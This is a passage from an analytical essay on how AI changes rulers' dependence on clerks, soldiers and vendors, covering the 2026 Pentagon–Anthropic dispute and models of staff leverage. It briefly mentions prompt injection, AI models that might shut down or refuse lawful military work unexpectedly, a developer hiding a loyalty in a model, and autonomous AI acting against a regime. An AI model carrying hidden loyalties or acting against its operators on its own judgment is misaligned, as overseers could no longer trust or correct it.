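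Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) also argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that when real threats are rare, even an accurate system will flag mostly innocent people. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a real threat to the regime, and a system classifies both threats and innocent people correctly 99 percent of the time. In a city of a million, it would flag 99 of the 100 threats and about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. If an officer needed a day to check each alarm, a single scan would occupy about 45 officers for a year. If the regime skipped the checks, it would punish thousands of innocent people and might turn them into opponents.

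Anastasopoulos and Lian say that better AI can't remove this dilemma. They are right that any threshold trades one kind of mistake for another, but the number of staff a ruler needs depends on the size of that trade-off. If the system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000, it would produce about 100 false alarms, which one officer could check in less than six months. Their stronger objection is that a regime may never reach that accuracy. It has few confirmed cases to learn from, its opponents change their habits, and local officials report too many threats or too few, depending on what their superiors want.

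Their account of Henan province in 2022 illustrates another risk for the ruler. Depositors who had lost access to their money in rural banks planned to travel and protest. Local officials reportedly stopped them by turning their Covid health codes red, which barred them from travelling. The technology was much simpler than a language model, but it let officials at a computer do what might otherwise have required police at every station. Automation had reduced the number of people whose cooperation the state needed, but the remaining officials could still use a national health measure to hide a local scandal.

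A ruler may also distrust AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because it may act against the regime, which can't punish software as it punishes people. This could be a reason to keep AI in a supportive role, although the Chinese guidelines mostly cite accuracy, secrecy and security.

### Cameras and gunmen in Iran

Iran's government tried to use AI against open defiance, which is a harder test than using it in a permit office. After the protests that began in 2022, it installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the law on covering their hair. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that women kept defying the law, and that in January 2026 millions of people joined the largest protests since the 1979 revolution.

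The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Cameras could identify women without headscarves, but to clear the streets the government still needed people willing to shoot. Its use of foreigners suggests an older way to depend less on one's own soldiers, since foreign fighters are less likely to have relatives in the crowd.

### Which delays remain without the rule of law

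Court challenges, bid protests, collective bargaining and legal rights to a human decision delay automation only where the government respects them. In Russia, for example, facial recognition in the Moscow metro identified Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone in 2019. He won his case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, but by then Russia no longer recognised the court's authority.

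Unreliable output and hacking are problems for any government that uses AI. China's guidelines call for offices to defend their models against prompt injection, which also worries American agencies.

Poor records, secrecy and fear of blame exist in any large organisation, but false reporting is probably worse under an autocrat, because officials who report failure risk their careers and no free press exposes those who hide it. Some officials gain leverage as a result, since the ruler still needs whoever knows the real figures. They may lose that leverage if he can get the same facts from a hotline or a bank's records.

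China's experience suggests that removing the legal obstacles shortens the early delays in adoption more than the later ones. Some offices had a new model within weeks, yet almost two years after R1 came out, most of the systems described here still hand their work to an official. Because Chinese leaders have chosen to keep those officials, China's experience can't show how quickly the state could do without them.

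## New dependence on vendors and technical staff

Chinese offices could run DeepSeek's R1 on their own computers, but a government that uses Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini depends on the company that makes the model, and often on other companies that run the computers and connect the model to official records. Sceptics can therefore argue that AI shifts a ruler's dependence to different people. He may no longer need 5,700 clerks to decide benefit claims, but he needs the people who keep the system working, and they might refuse his orders as the clerks once could.

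If replacing state workers with AI makes a ruler dependent on vendors and technical staff, the ruler still needs people, as the argument for delay assumes, but many of them work outside the state. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the best evidence so far of how much leverage such people have.

### Who can still refuse

A model's developer can decline to sell it, forbid some uses by contract, or train it to turn down certain requests. How soon a refusal affects an agency depends on where the model runs. If the agency reaches the model through the developer's servers, the developer can cut off access immediately. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Techdirt reported that Anthropic then shut down access to both. If the government runs a copy on its own network, the developer may be unable to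 disable it but can still withhold the next version.

Cloud companies, which rent out computers, can also cut off a customer quickly. Chip makers have less immediate power because the chips they have already sold keep working, but they can stop a state from expanding its computing or replacing chips that fail.

*Integrators* connect a model to an agency's data and procedures. Palantir, for example, built Claude into Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system. Inside the government, security staff can refuse to approve a new model, and the engineers who maintain a system can stop repairing it.

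A working system needs all these groups, but it may need only one willing supplier of each kind. Suppose a ruler wants AI for a purpose that many companies would find abhorrent, and each company has a 30 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. If he can choose among four developers, the chance that all of them refuse is less than 1 percent (0.3⁴). If only one integrator understands his police database, the chance that he finds no willing integrator is 30 percent. That integrator would have far more leverage than any of the developers, even if its software were much less impressive.

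### How the dispute began

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Pentagon security officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Claude was also the first AI model the military approved for its classified networks, as Air Force Times reported.

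Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but the company had no technical way to enforce these limits. Anthropic couldn't see what Pentagon staff asked Claude, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet reliably carry out such warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't address. The argument about weapons depends on Claude's limits in early 2026, so a better model could remove it, whereas the argument about surveillance becomes stronger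 as AI improves.

Relations worsened after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that press reports connected the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote that the episode had raised concern that the company might disable its software.

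On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk" and bar it from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that national security depends on it.

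Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during that period. Huamani (2026), in *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal*, reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours later. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, and within three days the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

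### Seven months to remove Claude

Some civilian agencies dropped Claude almost immediately. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government's personnel office blocked access as soon as Trump gave the order, and Claude was gone from the Treasury's systems by the end of the following week. An agency that mainly uses a model as a chatbot can switch it off and tell staff to use another.

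The Pentagon had a worse case of *vendor lock-in*, or dependence on one supplier because switching would be slow, costly or disruptive. People familiar with Maven told Air Force Times in March that the system relied on prompts and automated workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would have to switch to another model and rebuild parts of its software. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor said only that recertification could take months.

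Some staff also delayed. A Pentagon technologist said colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to automate tasks. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping Anthropic and the government would settle. Some officials who had lost Claude went back to searching data by hand in Excel. One official said staff were complying because nobody wanted to end their career over it.

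This was the kind of quiet resistance Lipsky described, but officials were stalling to keep an AI system rather than to protect human jobs. One contractor said the Pentagon's career IT staff hated the order because they had finally made military users comfortable with AI. Once staff have built their work around AI, their habits may make it harder to remove.

The replacement took less time than Saunders had estimated. In June, Tech Times reported in *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by 10 September Michael had told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago". On 5 October, according to the South Korean outlet iNews24, the BBC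 reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had missed its end-of-August target because Claude was part of so many systems.

Claude therefore seems to be gone from the Pentagon's systems, about seven months after the designation. Saunders may have been right about the usual process, but Hegseth had made the change a priority, and the Pentagon already had agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI from July 2025. A country with only one supplier might have needed 18 months or more.

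It's harder to tell what problems the switch caused. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television in October that the switch had had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Michael had helped bring about the change and Palantir supplies Maven, so neither man had much reason to admit to problems. In March, staff and contractors had described Claude as better than the alternatives, although those improved over the following months.

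In April, a month after the designation, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy Anthropic's new model Mythos, which is especially good at finding security flaws in software.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she found no real evidence that Anthropic would do so. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. Lin concluded that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. She also ruled against Trump's order to other agencies, but the Pentagon could still choose a different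 supplier.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's other designation. A 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, and the majority held that the law doesn't require a bad motive. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

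Anthropic also argued that it had no remote "kill switch". The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quotes them. By this reasoning, a supplier has power because its customer needs updates. Weapons usually still work after a year, but a year-old model may be well behind the one an enemy is using.

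Lin had placed more weight on testing. Each new Claude is a separate model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. Government lawyers argued that models are too large and opaque for officials to evaluate as they would hardware. But that would be a problem with any supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Testing would probably reveal a model that openly refuses military work, but it might miss a loyalty that the developer had hidden in the model.

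Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk being called a national security threat too. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute sided with the Pentagon, arguing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the military faces too much uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

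Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Winning could restore Anthropic's right to compete for defence work, but it wouldn't oblige the Pentagon to bring Claude back. The government had got most of what it wanted before the courts finished, as it had with the federal unions in 2025.

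### What the refusal achieved

Sceptics can fairly say that the state struggled to remove Claude. The president and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, both ordered its removal, but the Pentagon missed its deadline. During the war with Iran the military kept using Claude after Hegseth had called it a risk, presumably because it had nothing as good ready. If removing one model takes seven months, a government that relied on a single AI system for its taxes, benefits and policing could hardly risk a dispute with the company behind it.

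But Anthropic's refusal of new terms didn't stop any publicly known operation, and the Pentagon ended up with other models for its classified work. Anthropic had less leverage than the difficulty of removing Claude suggests, since the models already on Pentagon networks kept running while the Pentagon replaced them. The Pentagon had months to find another vendor, whereas a strike by clerks stops their work the same morning.

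The government could also hurt Anthropic more than Anthropic could hurt the government. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company feared that the full set of penalties could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times that amount. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of working with it. A supplier that might lose so much over one contract has a strong reason to give in, and Anthropic's competitors could see what happened when it refused. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling would leave US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

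On balance, the dispute is better evidence that a determined government can overcome a supplier's refusal than that suppliers will restrain governments. But it's one case, and the Pentagon said it wanted Claude only for lawful purposes. If a president asked for AI to arrest members of Congress, several companies might refuse at once, and some officials might refuse to help punish those companies.

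The dispute also did not prolong human jobs, although staff did some searches by hand for a while. The Pentagon replaced one AI model with others. Vendor lock-in may therefore keep a ruler dependent on his supplier for longer without delaying the replacement of his staff.

### A few executives instead of thousands of clerks

A company can refuse more easily than a workforce can. Anthropic's leaders made their decision within two days of meeting Hegseth. They didn't need to persuade thousands of colleagues or wonder whether the others would join them, as soldiers and civil servants must, often without success. They could also pay lawyers to fight in two courts at once. Refusing is also less risky for a wealthy executive, who can afford to resign, than for a clerk, who may lose her income.

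As with the 48 signers, though, such a small group is easier for a ruler to overcome. He can threaten or bribe a handful of executives, or persuade their shareholders to replace them.

Competition among developers is a larger weakness. Each police officer who refuses an order reduces what the state can do, and if three quarters of the force refuses, the rest can't patrol the whole city. But if three of four AI developers refuse, the fourth can run more copies of its model, provided it has enough computers. A developer's refusal may therefore accomplish little unless all its capable rivals refuse too. Hegseth made much the same point at the February meeting, when he told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers.

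Private companies may also use their leverage for purposes other than protecting the public. A developer that a government can't replace could demand higher prices, lighter regulation or a contract that excludes its competitors. Hegseth objected that "unelected tech executives" shouldn't decide what the armed forces may do. Soldiers are also unelected, but they come from all over the country and often have relatives among the people they might have to shoot. A company's leaders are a much narrower group, and some of its shareholders may live abroad.

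Engineers at these companies have some leverage, since a developer that lost its best researchers would soon fall behind. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief in support of Anthropic, although both companies were competing for Anthropic's work. But they filed it in a personal capacity, and filing a brief doesn't involve withholding labour. Techdirt quotes a transcript in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees who might have views on the strikes on Iran or the operation in Venezuela, "You don't get to weigh in on that." If employees resigned in protest, the models they had already built would still work.

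### How a state could free itself from suppliers

Downloadable models are the simplest protection against a supplier's refusal. Once a state has a copy, the developer can't take it back or see how officials use it. Sankar said the Pentagon's options now include such models, among them Nvidia's Nemotron. They may be less capable than the best commercial models, but they may still be good enough for a ruler who wants to watch dissidents or sort arrest lists.

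Buying from several companies also reduces dependence on any one of them. Michael said it was a mistake for the Pentagon to rely on a single model, "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". According to Stan, Sankar said that people who build AI applications at the Pentagon now choose which models to use. If a system can accept any of several approved models, replacing one might take days instead of seven months. Another vendor's refusal would then be less effective, because the Pentagon learned from Anthropic's refusal to avoid lock-in.

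A government can also own its data centres. This would free it from cloud companies, though not from chip makers, and would give some leverage to the technicians it hired to run them.

AI may reduce the need for those technicians. The kind of AI that rewrote Bun could help an integrator rebuild a system around a new model. If AI can also find and repair faults, a ruler might need very few people who understand his systems. He would still depend on whoever makes the repair AI, unless he has a copy of that too.

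### Why suppliers could become harder to replace

The need for updates strengthens the suppliers' position. Suppose a developer releases a new version every three months that makes 20 percent fewer mistakes than the last. A state that loses access for seven months misses two versions, so its system makes about 56 percent more mistakes than the newest one (1/0.8²). After three years without access, it has missed twelve versions, and its system makes about 15 times as many mistakes (1/0.8¹²). A supplier's refusal to provide updates could therefore become very serious if no other supplier has kept up, even if it hardly matters in the first month.

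How much it hurts a ruler when a supplier withholds new models depends on whom he faces. If a foreign army has the newest models, he can't let his own fall three years behind, and old software may also be open to attacks that newer versions resist. But an unarmed population doesn't become much harder to control because better models exist elsewhere. Suppliers therefore have less leverage over domestic repression than over national defence, even though their refusal to help with repression might matter most to the public.

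The shortage of technical experts that GAO found at agencies also strengthens suppliers. Without such experts, a government has to take the supplier's word that a system works or that switching would be dangerous. A good model also isn't enough if nobody has connected it to the tools staff use. One US official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home, and blamed the lack of connections to email and other tools rather than the quality of the models.

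Suppliers' leverage also grows as staff forget how to work without AI. Pentagon officials could go back to Excel in March because they still knew how to do the searches themselves. In an office that has relied on AI for ten years, nobody may remember how to assess a tax return by hand, and the written procedures may be out of date. A cautious ruler could keep a reserve of trained staff who regularly do some of the work without AI, as pilots practise landing without an autopilot. They would make him less dependent on his supplier, but he would have to keep them loyal.

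## How much replacement it takes before staff lose their leverage

The number of trained staff a ruler needs to keep in reserve depends on how much of the work AI already does and how much of it he can go without. The same two quantities determine whether the rest of his staff can still stop him by refusing to cooperate. Staff may lose their leverage years before AI can run a tax office or a police force with no people at all, which is the point sceptics tend to ask about.

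### When any clerk can cover for another

Much office work is *replaceable*, in the sense that each case counts separately and an office with half its staff completes about half its cases. Suppose AI does a share a of a state function, staff do the rest, and the ruler needs at least a share t of the normal output. If a fraction r of the staff refuse to work, output falls to a + (1 − a)(1 − r). The ruler copes as long as

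r ≤ (1 − t)/(1 − a).

If a ruler can manage with 70 percent of the usual tax assessments (t = 0.7), he can survive a refusal by 30 percent of his clerks when AI does none of the work. Once AI does 40 percent of the work, he can survive a refusal by half of them. Once AI does 70 percent, he can survive a refusal by all of them. He may want them back, since they were still doing 30 percent of the work, but he doesn't have to concede anything to get them.

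The delay is much shorter if the ruler can get by on less than normal output. If AI starts from nothing and takes over another 5 percent of the work each year, full replacement takes 20 years. But a ruler who needs only 70 percent of normal output can survive a total walkout after 14 years, and one who needs only 40 percent can survive it after eight.

AI can also do more work during a strike if its owner has the computers to run more copies. If it can double its output, a ruler who needs 70 percent of the work done can withstand a strike once AI normally does 35 percent, which takes seven years in this example. But offices usually give AI the easy cases and leave the hard ones to people, so the extra copies may not be able to do the strikers' work, though a ruler who doesn't mind mistakes could use them anyway.

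A leader who replaces some of his staff with AI also chooses who stays. Suppose 400 of his 1,000 clerks would refuse a particular order. Without AI, he can't afford to lose that many, so he has to back down. Once AI does 40 percent of the work, he keeps only 600 clerks. If he picks them at random, about 240 will refuse and he loses 24 percent of his output, which he can tolerate. If he knows who the 400 are, he can dismiss them, and nobody left will refuse.

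The formula assumes that AI keeps working after the staff leave. A tool that only assists staff does nothing once they leave, but it can still affect their leverage. New dispatchers on Shenzhen's hotline handle 1.73 times as many calls with AI as before. If the city had 1,000 of them and kept them all, about 400 could handle 70 percent of the old number of calls, so about 600 could refuse to work before the service fell below that level. If it cut the staff to about 580, a refusal by about 175 would push it below 70 percent. A government that uses all its efficiency gains to save money on staff therefore makes it possible for fewer people to disrupt the service.

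### When one missing step stops everything

Other work is *indispensable*, meaning that it produces nothing unless every step is done. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), by the economist Michael Kremer, models this kind of production. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The model multiplies the quality of all the steps together, so one step with a quality of zero reduces the output to zero.

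Suppose a monthly benefit payment passes through ten teams, and each does its part correctly 90 percent of the time. About 35 percent of payments then come out right (0.9¹⁰). If AI takes over nine of the steps and gets each right 99 percent of the time, that share rises to about 82 percent. The last human team could always stop the payments by refusing to do its part, but the ruler now loses 82 correct payments out of every 100 when it refuses, up from 35 before.

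Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, reach a similar result for workers' incomes. In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among her tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, she can spend longer on the others and do them better, so her income can rise. They conclude that the usual measures of exposure to AI, which add up tasks as if they were independent, overstate how many workers AI will displace. Sceptics can fairly apply this to governments, since a finding that AI can do 90 percent of a ministry's tasks doesn't show that the minister is 90 percent of the way to managing without his staff.

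However, the last human team can gain leverage, and demand better pay than ever before, while the overall check on the ruler gets weaker. Suppose each of the ten teams has an independent 20 percent chance of refusing an illegal order. The chance that at least one team refuses is about 89 percent when people do every step but 20 percent when only one human team is left, so the ruler is much more likely to get his way.

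When a group of staff has a strong position, the ruler also has a reason to automate its work next. Dizikes (2026), in *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages*, describes research co-written by the economist Daron Acemoglu, which found that US firms since 1980 often used automation to replace employees who earned a wage premium, even where this was not the most productive use of the technology. A ruler might similarly automate a step because the people who do it have become too powerful, even if AI does it badly.

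Staff could gain leverage for years and then lose it in a single reorganisation. Gans and Goldfarb find that employers may have to automate several tasks together or none of them, even if the technology improves smoothly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) emphasises the order of tasks and the cost of handing work from one worker or machine to another. A clerk who works between two automated steps adds two hand-offs, so an agency may save money by automating her step as well, even if she does it slightly better than AI.

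### Tax, benefits, policing and command

Most state functions contain both kinds of work. Tax assessment is largely replaceable, because an unexamined return costs the state only the revenue it would have brought in. Where employers deduct income tax from wages, much of the money arrives before any clerk looks at a return. But the few people who can change the tax system's software or its link to the banks may control an indispensable step.

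In a benefits system, thousands of officials can decide separate claims, but one small team may release all the payments. That team's leverage depends on who goes unpaid if it stops work. A ruler might tolerate a month without disability benefits much more easily than a month without army wages, so the clerk who runs the military payroll may have more leverage than a whole office of benefit caseworkers.

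In policing, patrols are mostly replaceable, but arresting a dissident takes a chain of steps, since someone has to identify, find, seize and hold him. Lian argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026) that AI gives autocrats extraordinary powers of surveillance, but that "seeing is not enforcing" and their henchmen can still shirk, defect or disobey. Iran's cameras could identify women without headscarves but could not clear the streets.

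Better surveillance can reduce the number of enforcers a ruler needs. If it lets him find the 50 organisers of a march in advance, he might need 200 officers to arrest them at home instead of 5,000 to disperse the crowd, and he could choose the 200 for loyalty. But Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that AI moves a regime's uncertainty about its opponents into models, thresholds and security reviews. This creates a new job, because someone has to set the threshold at which the system flags a person as a threat, and that official could quietly protect thousands of people.

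Military and political commands also pass through a chain of people, any of whom can break it by refusing. But even when a step is essential, someone else may be able to perform it. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused, but the next official in line fired the prosecutor that same evening.

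The holder of a last step therefore has lasting leverage only if the ruler can't find a substitute in time. Rare skill makes a substitute harder to find, but AI may make that skill less rare. Gans notes in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, that employment in an occupation may rise while wages fall, because the work no longer requires scarce expertise. Staff numbers are therefore a poor guide to leverage. A government could similarly end up with more officials who each have less leverage, because almost anyone could do their jobs with AI.

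Staff leverage can also depend on what staff know and managers don't. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025) models a firm that doesn't know which tasks its workers prefer. If workers hide little, automating one task makes the other tasks cheaper for the firm and reduces the surplus that workers generate. If they hide a lot, automation can make the other tasks more expensive and increase that surplus. The model is about firms rather than state agencies, and what clerks hide is usually about their work, not which tasks they prefer. But if workers who generate more surplus are harder to do without, the same software could reduce the leverage of staff whom managers understand well and increase it for staff they understand poorly.

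### A small force that nobody opposes

Soldiers can lose their leverage at a much lower level of automation than clerks. Forethought argues that automating part of a military could be enough for a coup, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Sixty troops were enough to depose President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Forethought also lists Gabon, where 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba in the 1960s, but French troops intervened and restored him within days.

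A minority of the army can carry out a successful coup because the rest may stay out. Soldiers may fear a bloodbath, think the public supports the coup, or not understand what is happening until it is over. They may also want to be on the winning side. In his interview on the podcast AXRP (2025), Davidson credited this last point to the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that a coup succeeds once soldiers expect it to.

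The formula for replaceable work doesn't apply to soldiers. A clerk who stays at home reduces the taxes a ruler collects, but a soldier who stays in his barracks doesn't hurt him if machines can do the job, and is one fewer possible opponent. Suppose loyal machines make up 10 percent of a force, and each can match one human soldier. Even if no human soldiers fight for the ruler, he wins unless more than 11 percent of them fight against him (0.1/0.9). In the tax office, automating 10 percent of the work would only have raised the refusal rate he could survive from 30 to 33 percent.

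Refusing orders used to be enough to stop a ruler, but partial automation can make refusal barely matter. Soldiers would then have to attack his machines, which takes more courage than disobeying an order, and trust that others would join them. Forethought adds that a head of state who can't take control of the remaining forces might still paralyse them by exploiting a flaw in the command structure or by hacking.

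Eleven percent is still a lot of soldiers, and in some armies they would probably act. Davidson said that US military personnel are very strongly opposed to breaking the law and expect their colleagues to be too. According to Singh's theory, that expectation would help protect the constitution, because a plotter couldn't easily persuade people that everyone else had already accepted the coup. Seizing a capital is also easier than running a country, which requires taxes, electricity and food. Clerks and engineers might therefore still have leverage over the ruler after the soldiers had lost theirs.

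### How few supporters a ruler has to please

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, presents a theory of what happens when a ruler depends on fewer people. It distinguishes two groups. The *selectorate* is everyone with some say in who leads. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader can't do without. In a democracy the coalition may include millions of voters, while a dictator may need only some generals, police chiefs and businessmen.

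The theory also explains why a small coalition can be loyal. Let R be the state's revenue, S the size of the selectorate and W the size of the coalition. A supporter who helps a challenger win has a W/S chance of a place in the new coalition, where his share would be at most R/W, so he can expect at most R/S on average from switching sides. The ruler has to pay each supporter slightly more than that, so keeping the whole coalition costs about W × R/S.

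If a ruler has revenue of $1 billion, a selectorate of 100,000 and a coalition of 1,000, each supporter costs him about $10,000 and the whole coalition costs $10 million. If AI lets him manage with 100 supporters, the total falls to $1 million. He can spend the rest of the revenue as he likes, and people outside the coalition have no claim on it.

But AI might also shrink the selectorate. Suppose only 200 people understand the machines that keep the ruler in power, and he needs the support of 100 of them. Each supporter now has an even chance of a place in a challenger's coalition, so the ruler must pay each about $5 million, or half the state's revenue in total. Sceptics could use this example to argue that a ruler who replaces thousands of ordinary policemen with a few specialists, some of whom may work for his suppliers, gains much less freedom than he expects. Stalin's subordinates, by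 contrast, knew he could replace almost any of them, because the communists had opened high office to people of any class.

The political scientist Jessica Weeks has criticised the theory for assuming that a ruler's closest supporters lose everything if he falls. Many have their own sources of power, and a respected general may expect to keep his command under the next government. Such people are more dangerous to a ruler than the theory implies, and reducing their number doesn't necessarily make those who remain less dangerous.

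The theory also predicts that a ruler with a small coalition will favour private rewards, such as cash and houses, over public goods such as schools, because buying off a few people is cheaper. There is some historical evidence that the public gains when rulers need many people. Von Knebel (2026) writes in *Tearing at the Seams?* that European states passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when leaders needed mass armies and the taxes to pay for them. He thinks the vote was a credible way to compensate people for risking their lives. If a partly automated army needs a tenth as many recruits, its leaders have less reason to offer such a bargain. However, von Knebel considers military automation only a contributing threat to democracy, and worries more about the automation of ordinary work and the inequality it could bring.

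### Influence that fades before the jobs do

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over the state without any ruler planning it. It compares the future state to countries that depend on oil revenue. An oil state can pay for its army and keep important families happy without taxing most of its citizens, so it has less need to listen to them. A government that taxed a few AI companies instead of millions of workers might also have less need to listen to its citizens, even if it still employed many officials.

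In one simple model of wages, AI takes over every task in a fixed amount of time. Wages rise at first, as in the O-ring model, and then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks. Leverage might follow the same path. Officials would then look strongest shortly before they lost it, and a sceptic who saw officials' pay rising could wrongly conclude that AI was making them more secure.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest why staff might lose leverage early. Once a job looks likely to disappear, employers stop training people for it and young people stop learning it. A tax authority that expects AI to assess returns in five years may close its training school now. It then depends more on its existing experts for a while, but when they retire it has nobody to replace them, and turning to AI becomes the easy choice.

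They expect parliaments and elections to continue formally while politicians increasingly ask AI which laws to pass and what the existing ones mean. Officials could come to depend on AI in the same way. A caseworker might keep her job and her authority to overrule AI, but if it supplies all her information about a case, she has little independent basis for refusing to carry out a decision.

This scenario is hypothetical. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment share the assumption that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. Officials who noticed the decline early might organise against it while they still had leverage, as New York's unions did. The scenario also depends on the kind of work. Influence can fade gradually in a tax office, but where one step of the work requires a person, staff may keep their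 influence until it no longer does.

### What the remaining people can still do

Sceptics can reply that states have many bottlenecks that nobody notices until someone stops work. In January 2019, during a 35-day shutdown of the US government, about ten air traffic controllers stayed at home. Their absence briefly halted flights into New York's LaGuardia airport, and President Trump agreed to reopen the government that afternoon. Many other pressures had built up by then, but about ten absences in critical posts seem to have achieved more than weeks of complaints from hundreds of thousands of unpaid employees.

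The best counterexample comes from the same profession. In August 1981 nearly 13,000 US controllers went on strike, and President Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them two days later. Supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had stayed at work kept a reduced schedule of flights going. The strikers had thought they were indispensable, but the government could replace them because it had prepared for a strike and was willing to accept fewer flights. A ruler who expects trouble could use AI as Reagan used the supervisors, to keep just enough of a service running while he finds new staff.

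Staff who can't stop the work may still be able to sabotage it. In an O-ring process, an engineer can ruin the whole result by corrupting one step, even if AI does every other step correctly. AI may catch crude sabotage, but someone who has maintained a system for years knows which errors look like accidents.

Staff can also leak. Unlike their usual leverage, this depends only on whether they can see what the ruler is doing, not on whether he needs their work, so it survives deep staff cuts. If each person who knows about a secret plan has a 1 percent chance of revealing it, a plan that involves 1,000 people will almost certainly come out. With 100 people, the chance is still about 63 percent, although such a small group could probably never stop the work by refusing. With ten, it falls to about 10 percent. Forethought makes a related point about armies, which nobody has been able to build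 in secret because it took so many people. That protection disappears if AI can do both the design and the manufacturing.

Finally, dismissed staff can still endanger a ruler. *Algorithmic A-Legality* predicts that AI will leave authoritarian regimes with more "redundant and disaffected citizens". Former soldiers and police officers are a particular danger because they know how to fight and how the state works. After the US occupation authority dissolved Iraq's army in 2003, some of its former soldiers joined the insurgency. A cautious ruler might therefore keep paying people he no longer needs, though they could no longer gain leverage by refusing to work.

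A warning from inside is also useful only if someone outside can act on it. The officials who refused Nixon's order to fire the Watergate special prosecutor in 1973 didn't save the prosecutor's job, but their departure drew public attention to what Nixon had done. Public anger forced him to accept a new prosecutor within two weeks, and he resigned the following August. He still faced a Congress that could impeach him, courts that he obeyed and newspapers that he didn't control. If a ruler has already removed these checks, resignations may only help him identify which posts to automate next.

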